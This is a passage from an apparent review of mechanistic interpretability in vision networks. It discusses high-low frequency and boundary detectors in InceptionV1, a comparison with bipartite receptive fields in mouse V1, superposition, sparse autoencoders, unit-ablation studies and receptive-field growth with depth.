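A simplified detector with only two positions shows how the circuit works. Let H be the response of the fine-detail group and L the response of the coarse group, each either 0 or 1 on the left and on the right. A unit for detail on the left computes

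response = ReLU(H_left − H_right − L_left + L_right)

| Image | H_left | H_right | L_left | L_right | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Coarse on the left, fine on the right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine throughout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse throughout | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine on the left, blank on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
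| Blank on the left, coarse on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum for the reversed image is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A uniform texture excites the unit on one side and inhibits it equally on the other, so the two effects cancel. In the last two rows, half the pattern produces half the response, so you can't tell from a moderate response in this simplified unit whether the image contained any fine detail.

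In the real filters, the weights in each column are roughly in the ratio 1:2:1. Schubert and colleagues noticed that this resembles the Sobel filter, a standard detector of changes in brightness. In effect, a high-low frequency detector applies an edge filter to a map of texture rather than brightness. Although the feature was a surprise, its selectivity for angle arises much as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for simple cells, whose geniculate inputs have round fields and no preferred angle.

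The input from unit 181 of conv2d2 fits this pattern less well. Its weights into one of the detectors are arranged like those of the fine-detail group, even though the unit already seems to detect a contrast between textures and so could have signaled a border at a particular angle. Schubert and colleagues suggested that it may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies.

### Boundary detectors

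In the next layer, mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors contribute mainly to units that detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b units by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Eight of the top twenty help detect some kind of boundary. Other units that use the detectors respond to bumps, hourglass shapes, lines, curves or textures.

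Unit 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects, or between an object and its background. It receives input from edge detectors, colour-contrast units, units that detect the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors. Some of the strongest weights into boundary detectors come from edge detectors, but an edge alone can be misleading, since the edges of a stripe on a shirt don't mark the boundary of an object. A change of texture or focus in the same place makes a boundary more likely.

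The boundary detectors respond about equally whichever side has the fine detail. Unit 345 has strong positive weights from detectors for detail on the left and detectors for detail on the right. Adding opposite detectors removes the difference between the two directions, as adding opposite Gabor filters does in a complex Gabor unit. The step from simple to complex cells therefore has a counterpart three layers later, for a different property of the image.

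Negative weights are useful here too. Unit 314 detects a double boundary. High-low frequency detectors at some angles excite it, and detectors at other angles inhibit it where the object should be continuous, because a boundary there is evidence against the shape.

These circuits fit the stronger form of the claim that later features combine earlier ones. However, InceptionV1 detects an object's outline partly from texture, colour and focus, whereas the usual account of the hierarchy has edges forming shapes and shapes forming objects. A search limited to combinations of edges would miss much of the information the network uses to locate an object's boundaries.

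### The same feature in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found individual units like these in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The units lay 29 to 33 per cent of the way through each network's layers, and in each network they formed a family that covered the full circle of angles. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3, factorizing the weights again gave a fine-detail group and a coarse group with nearly opposite spatial arrangements.

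The agreement in depth is less exact than it sounds, because AlexNet has only eight layers and moving the units by one layer would change their relative depth by more than ten percentage points. All these networks were also trained on ImageNet. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, Schubert and colleagues reported only "candidate" detectors, for three directions. They expected the feature to form with most practical datasets but could imagine an artificial dataset with which it would not.

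Photography may help explain why the feature is so common. Photographers often focus on a subject and let the background blur, so a change in sharpness is a good clue to where the subject ends. Schubert and colleagues mentioned this background blur, which photographers call bokeh, and noted that blur can also be a depth cue in virtual reality. The feature would be less useful to a network trained on images in which everything is in focus.

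Universality was still a conjecture when Olah and colleagues set it out in *Zoom In*. They suspected it was true, but could not say whether the few low-level features they had found in several networks were "the exception or the rule". They thought the answer should determine how people do this research. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every model. If it mostly failed, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope these did not change every year.

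Olah and colleagues also extended the idea of universality to brains. One test would be a feature that researchers found first in networks and only later in an animal. Curve detectors could not provide this test because physiologists had long known about cells selective for curvature. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

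### Inception loops

Physiologists can show a neuron only a small fraction of all possible images, so they usually choose gratings, bars or objects that they already think are relevant. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues published a method that depends less on such choices, the inception loop. It has four steps:

1. Record how many neurons respond to a large set of photographs.
2. Train a convolutional network to predict those responses.
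3. Use the network to create an image that should excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible.
4. Show that image to the same animal and measure the neuron's response.

The third step is to apply feature visualization to a model of a neuron. Walker and colleagues used it to find a single "most exciting input" for each neuron in mouse V1. Some neurons responded strongly to patterns that did not look like Gabor filters.

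In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) created twenty different images for each neuron to find out how much variation it tolerates. They first showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded neurons in layers 2 and 3 of V1 by calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow. Overnight, they trained four networks, each with three convolutional layers, to predict the responses, and averaged the predictions. Across 33,714 neurons in fourteen mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new photographs was 0.71, after a correction for the neurons' own variability.

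To create the twenty images for a neuron, they started from its most exciting input, added different random noise to each copy and minimized

L = (1/20) · Σ max(0.85 − r(i)/r*, 0) − λ · min d(i, j)

r(i) is the predicted response to image i, and r* is the predicted response to the most exciting input. The first term falls to zero once every image reaches 85 per cent of r*. In the second term, d(i, j) is the pixel-by-pixel difference between images i and j, and the minimum is over all pairs, so each step pushes the two most similar images further apart. Ding and colleagues used the largest λ that still kept every image at 85 per cent, and called the results "varied exciting inputs".

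They first tried the method on simulated cells whose behaviour they knew. For a simple cell, simulated as a Gabor filter followed by a ReLU, the twenty images were nearly identical Gabor patterns. For a complex cell, simulated with the energy model, the images shared an orientation and stripe width but differed in phase. So the method can recover the tolerance that Hubel and Wiesel described, even though it doesn't test for that tolerance specifically.

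### Receptive fields in two parts

Some of the mouse neurons behaved like the simulated simple cells, and a small subset behaved like the complex ones. Others responded to any patch cut from a particular texture. For many neurons, part of the image stayed the same in all twenty versions, but the rest varied as though each version contained a different patch of one texture. Ding and colleagues called these cells bipartite because their receptive fields have two parts, a fixed subfield that requires a specific pattern in a specific position and a variable subfield that requires a certain texture, which can shift.

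Ding and colleagues then tested the images in eight mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting input, somewhat less than the 85 per cent the model predicted. They had picked these neurons at random from those with relatively diverse images, so the 500 are not a typical sample of V1. In other mice, they chose neurons without requiring diverse images and reported similar results.

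The table gives the mouse neurons' responses to several sets of comparison images, relative to their responses to the varied exciting inputs.

| Images shown to the mice | Relative response |
|---|---|
| The most exciting input, altered in random ways | 55% |
| Pieces of photographs similar to the most exciting input | 63% |
| Patches of one texture across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| A fixed pattern in one part and patches of a texture in the other | 86% |

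The images in the first two rows were closer to the most exciting input, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were, but they excited the neurons less. The neurons therefore do not merely respond to any similar image. The last two rows support the division into two parts, because a single texture excited the neurons weakly, while a combination of pattern and texture excited them almost as much as the original images did.

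The variable part mattered more than the fixed part. When Ding and colleagues removed most of the variable part from the most exciting input, the response fell to 33 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they removed most of the fixed part. In the simplified high-low frequency detector above, removing either side would leave 50 per cent.

Ding and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's images differed, on a scale where 0 matches an ideal simple cell and 1 an ideal complex cell. Across 10,228 neurons, the scores formed a continuous spectrum. This does not by itself show that V1 cells form a continuum between simple and complex, because a single score cannot distinguish a cell that tolerates small shifts everywhere from one that tolerates large shifts in half of its field. To separate these possibilities, they built images in which a fixed pattern and a texture overlapped across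 the whole receptive field, as they would for a mixture of a simple and a complex cell. In the model, these images were less varied and less effective than the two-part ones. Bipartite cells therefore seem to be a different kind of cell rather than a blend of simple and complex.

In about 77 per cent of neurons, the variable part had a higher spatial frequency than the other part, which is why they resemble high-low frequency detectors. Ding and colleagues then used the model to search more than a million pieces of bird photographs in which people had outlined the bird. The pieces that most excited a neuron were more likely than random ones to contain the outline, which tended to follow the division between the two parts of the receptive field.

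Another test used gratings in place of the bird and background. The gratings differed in frequency, in orientation, in both or in neither. For 99.1 per cent of neurons, the most effective image contained gratings that differed, compared with the 75 per cent expected by chance. A difference in frequency alone was most effective for 39 per cent of neurons, and one in orientation alone for 22 per cent. Most of the simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single uniform grating.

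Both tests took place only in the model. The effect of frequency was also modest when Ding and colleagues varied the content of one part and left the other unchanged. The median correlation between frequency and predicted response was 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. These correlations have the expected signs but are too weak to suggest that such a neuron responds mainly to frequency. The particular pattern and texture clearly matter as well.

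### Wiring and tolerance

The mouse data also help test the claim that tolerance comes from pooling similar units. If it does, a neuron should tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed it, and should receive its input from neurons with similar preferences. Ding and colleagues examined this in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse with an electron-microscope map of their connections. This approach is close to the experiment that Hubel and Wiesel called ideal but could not do.

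Strict selection left nineteen sending neurons and 706 connected pairs. Ding and colleagues compared these with 18,162 pairs in which the two cells' fibres passed close to each other without forming a synapse. Connected neurons had more similar preferred images than unconnected ones, as pooling requires. The diversity score rose by an average of 0.16 from the sending to the receiving neuron in connected pairs, and by 0.14 in the comparison pairs.

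That difference is small, and most of the rise was unrelated to the connections, because it also appeared in the comparison pairs. The published paper gives a P value of 0.04. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, an earlier preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues from April 2025, gives the same two averages with a P value below 0.0001, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the analysis. The published paper also reports that less tolerant neurons formed more synapses for a given length of contact, a trend based on the nineteen sending neurons.

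The scores came from a model that Ding and colleagues trained on another model's predictions, although they checked this procedure in three other mice. More importantly, the data did not include all the inputs to any one receiving neuron, so they cannot show that pooling produced the neuron's tolerance. The connections studied were within layers 2 and 3, whereas the feedforward account of V1 starts with simple cells in and near layer 4. The results give some support to Hubel and Wiesel's proposal but do not confirm their wiring diagram.

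### How good is the match?

In the published paper, Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may both use it to detect boundaries. The preprint's abstract went further, stating that similar patterns strongly activate some units in artificial networks and that this suggests "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this statement. Neither version reports a direct test on the units of an image classifier. Both rely on the 2021 article by Schubert and colleagues for the artificial side of the comparison.

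The fine and coarse groups that feed a high-low frequency detector respond to texture of the right frequency at almost any angle, so the detector should tolerate changes on both sides of the border, whereas a bipartite cell tolerates shifts on only one side. Ding and colleagues tested a version of their model in which both parts were variable textures, which is roughly the structure of a high-low frequency detector. According to the preprint, the resulting images produced only 69 per cent of the response predicted for the version with one fixed part. Applying the same method to the fifteen units of mixed3a would show how large the difference is, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

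*How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release, quotes Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, as saying that the predicted images, which a convolutional network designed, "are not fantasies of our AI model". The evidence largely supports him. The mouse neurons responded to the images, and a network with a different architecture produced similar ones. The model had also been trained only to predict neural activity, so none of its features could have come from training in classification. The experiments in mice confirmed the two-part structure more directly than a role in detecting boundaries, for which the main evidence is still the model's predictions.

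InceptionV1 and the model of the mouse neurons were both trained on ImageNet photographs. The mice had not grown up looking at ImageNet, so photography cannot explain why their neurons have this structure. However, the shared photographs could limit which structures the model can reveal, because it was trained only on the neurons' responses to such images.

The mouse cells are encouraging evidence for universality, but not the extremely strong evidence that Olah and colleagues hoped a successful prediction would provide. *Zoom In* made its suggestion first, in 2020, but did not specify an animal, a visual area or a result that would count against it. Ding and colleagues found the two-part fields with a general method and pointed out the resemblance afterwards, rather than setting out to test the suggestion. The idea that vision uses such a cue was also older than *Zoom In*. Ding and colleagues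 cite a 1986 experiment by Victor Klymenko and Naomi Weisstein on spatial frequency and the perception of figures, and note that people often see the higher-frequency region as the object.

It is also unclear how far a result from mice applies to primates, whose visual areas the hierarchical picture describes. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, trained animals to report which side of a screen contained a square figure. The figure and its background always moved in opposite directions. In one condition, the figure and background had gratings at right angles to each other. In another, both had irregular, natural-looking textures, so motion was almost the only clue to the figure's location.

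Two macaques scored above 90 per cent in every condition in their first session. Mice reached 88 per cent with the crossed gratings after seven days, but only about 71 per cent with the natural textures after thirteen. Three of four mice learned the texture task when trained slowly over 26 sessions, but their scores fell to about 60 per cent when Luongo and colleagues introduced new textures. When the images stopped moving, these mice still scored 87 per cent, whereas the macaques' scores dropped sharply. The mice had memorized which response went with each texture. Tree shrews also failed the texture task with new patterns, while mouse lemurs, which are primates, succeeded.

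These results are compatible with bipartite cells, since mice did well when the figure differed from the background in pattern. They suggest that mice depend on such differences much more than primates do. Luongo and colleagues reproduced the mice's behaviour, and the responses recorded in mouse visual cortex, with a simple feedforward network that had no special mechanism for separating objects from backgrounds. InceptionV1 is also a feedforward network, so a feature it shares with mouse V1 might be less important in an animal that separates objects by other means. Ding and colleagues did not record from primate neurons, and they recommend testing the finding next in species including nonhuman primates.

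## Object detectors built from parts, and neurons with several meanings

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The edges-to-objects account makes bolder predictions about later layers, where units that detect parts should feed units that detect whole objects. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, describes two circuits that match those predictions well, one for cars and one for dogs' heads. But in the layer after the car detector, units that mainly detect dogs also represent the car feature.

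### A car from windows and wheels

The car detector is a unit in mixed4c, the eighth of the network's twelve layers. Window detectors excite it at the top of its filter, and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom. An upright car matches this arrangement, so it should excite the unit much more than the same car upside down.

This satisfies the stronger form of the third claim, because a person can name the parts and the weights place them where cars have them. The evidence is weaker than for curves, though, because it consists mostly of weights, and interpreting them depends on having named the window and wheel units correctly. Olah and colleagues did not report tests using drawings of cars with the parts rearranged, or a hand-written copy of the circuit.

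### Dogs' heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, one set of units detects parts of dogs facing left and a mirror-image set detects the same parts facing right. At each step, units in one set inhibit their counterparts in the other. Units at the end of the circuit respond to heads facing either way.

The positions of the weights make sense here too. A unit that detects a head with a neck responds to a head only on the side where the head should be. At the joining step, left-facing heads excite the final unit in an area that extends from the centre in one direction, and right-facing heads do so in an area that extends in the opposite direction, so the snouts end up at the same point.

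Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this arrangement. A network could handle heads facing either way more simply by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any order. InceptionV1 does some of this, since parts of the head also influence the later detectors through more direct connections. Olah and colleagues did not say how much of the response comes through each route. They planned to test their account in a later article by editing the circuit's weights.

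The joining step is a union over cases, like the one in the complex Gabor units and in Hubel and Wiesel's proposal for complex cells. But a complex cell joins copies of one edge detector at slightly different positions, whereas the dog-head unit joins two different views of an object. The versions also compete before they join, which Hubel and Wiesel's diagram does not include. If l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and inhibition is as strong as excitation, then

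response = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l) = |l − r|

A pair of opposite Gabor filters gives the same expression. A clear head facing either way produces a response of 1, while equal evidence for both directions produces 0. A complex cell that added its inputs would respond most strongly to equal evidence for both. The real dog-head unit probably behaves in a way between these two, because the direct connections bypass the competition.

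### Where the car feature goes next

The weights from the car unit to the next layer, mixed4d, lead to a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to a dedicated car detector. In the hierarchical picture, units should become more specific with depth, but here the car unit, which has one meaning, feeds units that respond to both dogs and cars.

Olah and colleagues concluded from this order that the mixed units don't reflect a failure to tell cars from dogs. Mixed4c already has a unit for cars alone, so the mixing happens afterwards. They called this superposition and believe it frees units for more important tasks. The weights show that the mixing happens, but the explanation of why training favours it is a conjecture.

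Unit 55 of mixed4e, one layer later still, is a polysemantic neuron, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle visual property they share.

The dog-head unit also responds to two patterns, but both are dogs' heads. Whether a unit's patterns are related is sometimes a matter of judgement. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes two units in a version of the same architecture trained on scenes. One responds to horses and dogs, and could be a detector of four-legged animals. The other responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and is harder to name, though a white aircraft body is roughly an ellipsoid.

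Researchers also disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a typical neuron, or sometimes a typical combination of neurons, is understandable. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for features, treats polysemantic activity as the usual case and the Gabor filters of InceptionV1 as a lucky exception.

### Three features in two units

A small example shows how two units can store three features. Suppose that unit A responds to hounds and unit B to terriers, and that a car excites both units to 0.71. The features then correspond to these directions:

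hound = (1, 0), terrier = (0, 1), car = (0.71, 0.71)

To recover a feature, a unit in the next layer multiplies the activity x by the feature's direction d, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU:

response = ReLU(x · d − 0.71)

The threshold is there because the directions overlap. A hound alone gives a product of 0.71 with the car direction, and the threshold removes exactly that amount.

| Present at one position | Unit A | Unit B | Hound response | Terrier response | Car response |
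|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hound | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Car | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Hound and car | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hound and terrier | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

When only one object is present, the next layer identifies it correctly, even though A and B each have two meanings. The signal is weaker, however, because the threshold that removes false responses also removes most of the correct one. When a hound and a terrier appear together, the next layer falsely detects a car, and more strongly than it detects either dog. Because of this error, called interference, superposition works best for features that rarely occur together at the same position.

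Interference can be much smaller in a real layer. A space of n dimensions can contain only n mutually perpendicular directions, but Olah and colleagues pointed out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a layer of 500 units typically overlap by about 0.045, compared with 0.71 in the example.

### From units to directions

Superposition undermines the claim that each unit stands for one feature, because a unit can take part in several features and a feature can have no unit of its own. Someone who looked at the strongest responses of each unit in mixed4d might record many dog detectors and miss that the layer also represents cars. Superposition also makes circuits harder to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

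*Zoom In* already allowed for this by defining a feature as a direction (a weighted combination of units), which may or may not match a single unit. Researchers usually look for the right directions in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, as Gorton did for the missing curve detectors.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out three conditions that such a dictionary should meet. It should contain many more features than the layer has dimensions. Any two directions, scaled to length 1, should be nearly at right angles, so that |d(i) · d(j)| ≤ δ for some small δ. And each input should activate only a few features. Chiaburu and colleagues stressed that a dictionary could meet all three conditions without containing anything a person would recognize. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that it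 is unclear how much evidence finding interpretable features provides for superposition.

### Are single units special?

If features are directions, individual units might be no more meaningful than random directions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this for high-level units in 2013. Bau and colleagues tested this idea with a large set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

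For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the image regions where its response was in the top 0.5 per cent. They compared the marked region M with the region L that people had labelled with a concept:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over the dataset. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass it if they share eight pixels. However, changing the threshold did not change how the networks ranked.

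Bau and colleagues then replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes with 256 random perpendicular combinations of them. This is a rotation, r = Q f(x), where f(x) is the original activity and Q is the rotation matrix. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network classifies images just as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

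The units of this layer therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. A likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes units from other directions. The result does not show that each unit has one meaning, because Bau and colleagues kept only the best-matching concept for each unit. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, could be counted as a cat detector even though it also responds to cars.

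Batch normalization considerably reduced the number of detectors while slightly raising accuracy. InceptionV1 does not use batch normalization, so its units may be unusually easy to interpret, but an experiment on AlexNet alone is not enough to show this.

### Deleting selective units

A unit can have a clear meaning without being important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested importance by setting one unit's output to zero and measuring how much the network's performance suffered. They compared this damage with the unit's class selectivity:

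selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting the less selective units tended to do more harm. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units also did not appear to matter more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the best image for a single unit, may be misleading.

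This counts against treating class-selective units as the core of a network's recognition system, but the experiment measured selectivity only for classes. A curve detector can be very selective for curves, but it would have low class selectivity because photographs of many classes contain curves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not extend to selectivity for features. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a 2018 study by Ukita found that deleting units highly selective for orientation did more harm than deleting less selective ones.

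Average performance can also hide damage to one class. If deleting a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on one of 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting single units harmed particular classes more than removing random directions did, though the difference in overall accuracy was small. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing a selective unit worsened performance on its own category and improved it on the others.

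Superposition suggests another reason to interpret deletion experiments cautiously. If several units share the car feature, deleting one removes only part of it, and the network may still recognize cars. *Selectivity considered harmful* also points out that deletion can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them.

### Better directions in networks and brains

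Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, asked whether some combinations of units are easier to interpret than individual units. They scored each combination, or direction, by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most, as measured by another network. This measure agreed moderately well with human choices for early layers, so they concentrated on an early layer of a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10.

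They found candidate directions with K-means, which groups images that evoke similar activity, and used the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 units and the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is compatible with the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues, because units can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder than carefully chosen ones.

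Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage in brain recordings. One dataset contained the responses of 449 sites in macaque IT, the last area on the object-recognition route, to 1,379 images. Individual sites often responded to a mixture of things, while the K-means directions picked out faces, keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. A second dataset covered 159 neurons in a face-selective area. An earlier study had concluded that these cells individually encode separate, meaningful properties of faces, but Klindt and colleagues found that combinations of cells did so more clearly. A third dataset, from brain scans of eight people, provides less evidence about single neurons because each measurement combines the activity of many cells.

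These results weaken the claim that one cell stands for one feature, both in the cortex and in networks. They support superposition less strongly. K-means groups images by the activity they evoke, so the top images for each direction tend to look alike. Klindt and colleagues found an advantage for K-means even in untrained networks, which have learned no features. Superposition also requires more features than units, but 128 directions scored about as well as 512. The automatic judge, which matched people best on early layers of a network, may be less reliable for a late area such as IT.

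### Sparse autoencoders on newer vision models

Most recent work applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information among them. For InceptionV1, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers, which would make circuits harder to trace between layers. It leaves an account of the whole network to future work.

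Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether vision autoencoders produce features that people can understand. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image collections. They gave a language model captions of image patches, along with how strongly each patch had activated a feature, and the model proposed a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other captioned patches. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

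The autoencoders reproduced 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the models' activity, but average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A second measure, the Monosemanticity Score, was also very low. It measures how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another (*Beyond the Hard Budget*, 2026). The two measures did not agree, and neither correlated strongly with technical measures such as reconstruction quality. Sparser dictionaries also tended to have more overlapping directions, although in theory sparse features and nearly perpendicular directions should go together.

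The autoencoders did poorly, but this may be partly due to the test. Captions lose visual detail, and many of the descriptions were generic. The comparison with human judgement covered only two features, and its correlation of 0.62 had a wide uncertainty range, from 0.13 to 0.87. In the simplest kind of autoencoder, about half the features were active at once, so the representation was barely sparse. A better test would change one property of an image and observe which features respond. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that this is difficult in vision because it often requires images that differ in a single attribute.

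Dictionaries can also leave out a level of generality that the network represents, which matters for any hierarchy. When researchers train a larger autoencoder, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains why the broad feature may then disappear. If a picture of a poodle activates both a dog feature and a poodle feature, it uses two features where one might be enough, and the training penalizes that.

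### Could the hierarchy hold among features?

Defenders of the hierarchical picture can accept superposition and still claim that networks build objects from parts. Units in mixed4d respond to both cars and dogs, but a car direction might still combine wheels and windows, and later layers might use that direction to detect cars. On this view, superposition affects how a network stores its features but not the order in which it builds them. The car circuit gives this view some support, because the network has a clean car detector before it mixes cars with dogs.

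A claim about unspecified directions is hard to refute because there are vastly more directions than units, and a researcher who searches long enough may find some that fit. To test such a claim properly, researchers would first learn dictionaries for several successive layers and repeat the training to see which features recur. They would then trace the weights between those features and check that the weights place parts where the object has them. Finally, they would remove the wheel feature, which should weaken the car response and leave the dog response largely intact if the car feature depends on wheels. Untrained networks and random directions should fail the same test. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise stresses that researchers need controlled interventions as well as pictures of what activates a feature most.

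If mixed4d represents cars and dogs in superposition, a car and a dog at the same position should interfere with each other more than a car and an object that shares no units with the car.

Ordinary autoencoders describe the activity of one layer, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not cleanly reveal which features cause which. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict a processing step's output from its input, using a small set of active features. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders to look for circuits that lead from concrete visual features to abstract concepts. Its transcoders keep 1,024 features active at a time, so finding a circuit that a person can read requires further selection.

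Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, extended the method across layers. They predicted the output y(j) of a processing step in layer j from the features z(i) of that layer and all earlier ones:

y(j) ≈ Σ z(i) · W(i→j), for i ≤ j

The matrix W(i→j) contains the learned contributions of layer i's features to layer j. For image patches, each layer's own features explained most of its output, and only the token that summarizes the whole image drew broadly on earlier layers. One might expect large contributions from earlier layers if the network assembled objects from parts over several layers. But this result does not rule out such a hierarchy, because each layer computes its own features from an input that already includes the results of earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed,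 and a test of the hierarchy would also have to identify which features those contributions connect.

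## Whether features grow more complex with depth

The car and dog-head circuits show that InceptionV1 builds some complicated features out of simpler ones. In the broader edges-to-objects account, features in general become more complicated from layer to layer. Many neuroscientists have also expected successive layers to match successive areas of the visual cortex. Some of the increase in complexity with depth comes from the network's design, so it isn't evidence about what training produces.

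### What the design guarantees

Receptive fields widen with depth whatever the weights are. For a chain of layers, the width of a unit's field in pixels is

r = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) · … · s(l − 1)

The sum runs over the layers l. The width of the filter in layer l is k(l), and s(i) is the stride of layer i, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. The product of the earlier layers' strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in layer l's input, which is 1 for the first layer.

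Three layers of three-by-three filters with a stride of 1 have a field of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If each layer has a stride of 2, the field is 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 15 pixels. The table applies the formula to InceptionV1, using the widest filter in each layer and including the pooling steps between layers.

| Step | Filter width | Stride | Widest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
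| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| mixed3a | 5 | 1 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 1 | 91 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 107 |
| mixed4a | 5 | 1 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 5 | 1 | 235 |

By mixed4b, a unit's receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel image. Receptive fields also differ within a mixed layer. In mixed3b, they are up to 59, 75 or 91 pixels wide, depending on whether the unit's filter is one, three or five positions wide.

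An untrained copy of InceptionV1 has the same receptive fields as the trained network. A unit with a large receptive field could compute something as simple as the average brightness of the image. Each layer adds a non-linear step, so later units can compute functions that earlier ones cannot, but the architecture does not determine whether they do.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave the first few layers of an eight-layer network random weights, froze them and trained the rest on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. They cautioned that other settings might do much better, since training with three random layers had failed to converge. In this network, at least, larger receptive fields and more non-linear steps were not enough to produce useful features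 without training.

### Simple and complicated features in the same layer

The Circuits researchers' survey of the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1 shows a trend towards more complicated features in deeper layers. The first two layers contain mostly edge and colour-contrast units. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units detect lines, and a few detect tiny curves or corners. mixed3a adds small circles, triangles and simple eye detectors. mixed3b adds spirals, boundaries between objects and crude detectors for very small heads.

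Later layers still have simple features, however. Alongside its head detectors, mixed3b has units that compare the colour at the centre of their field with the colour around it, much as some conv2d2 units do. Nor is a feature that takes more steps to compute always more abstract. The absence of colour is as easy to describe as a vertical edge, but the units that detect it appear only in mixed3a, after lines and corners, because they combine many colour detectors and so take several steps to compute.

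Later layers can also use a detector for a complicated shape in a simple way. For example, they seem to use the triangle detectors in mixed3a mostly to detect several edges at once, or as one of many cues to a convex boundary.

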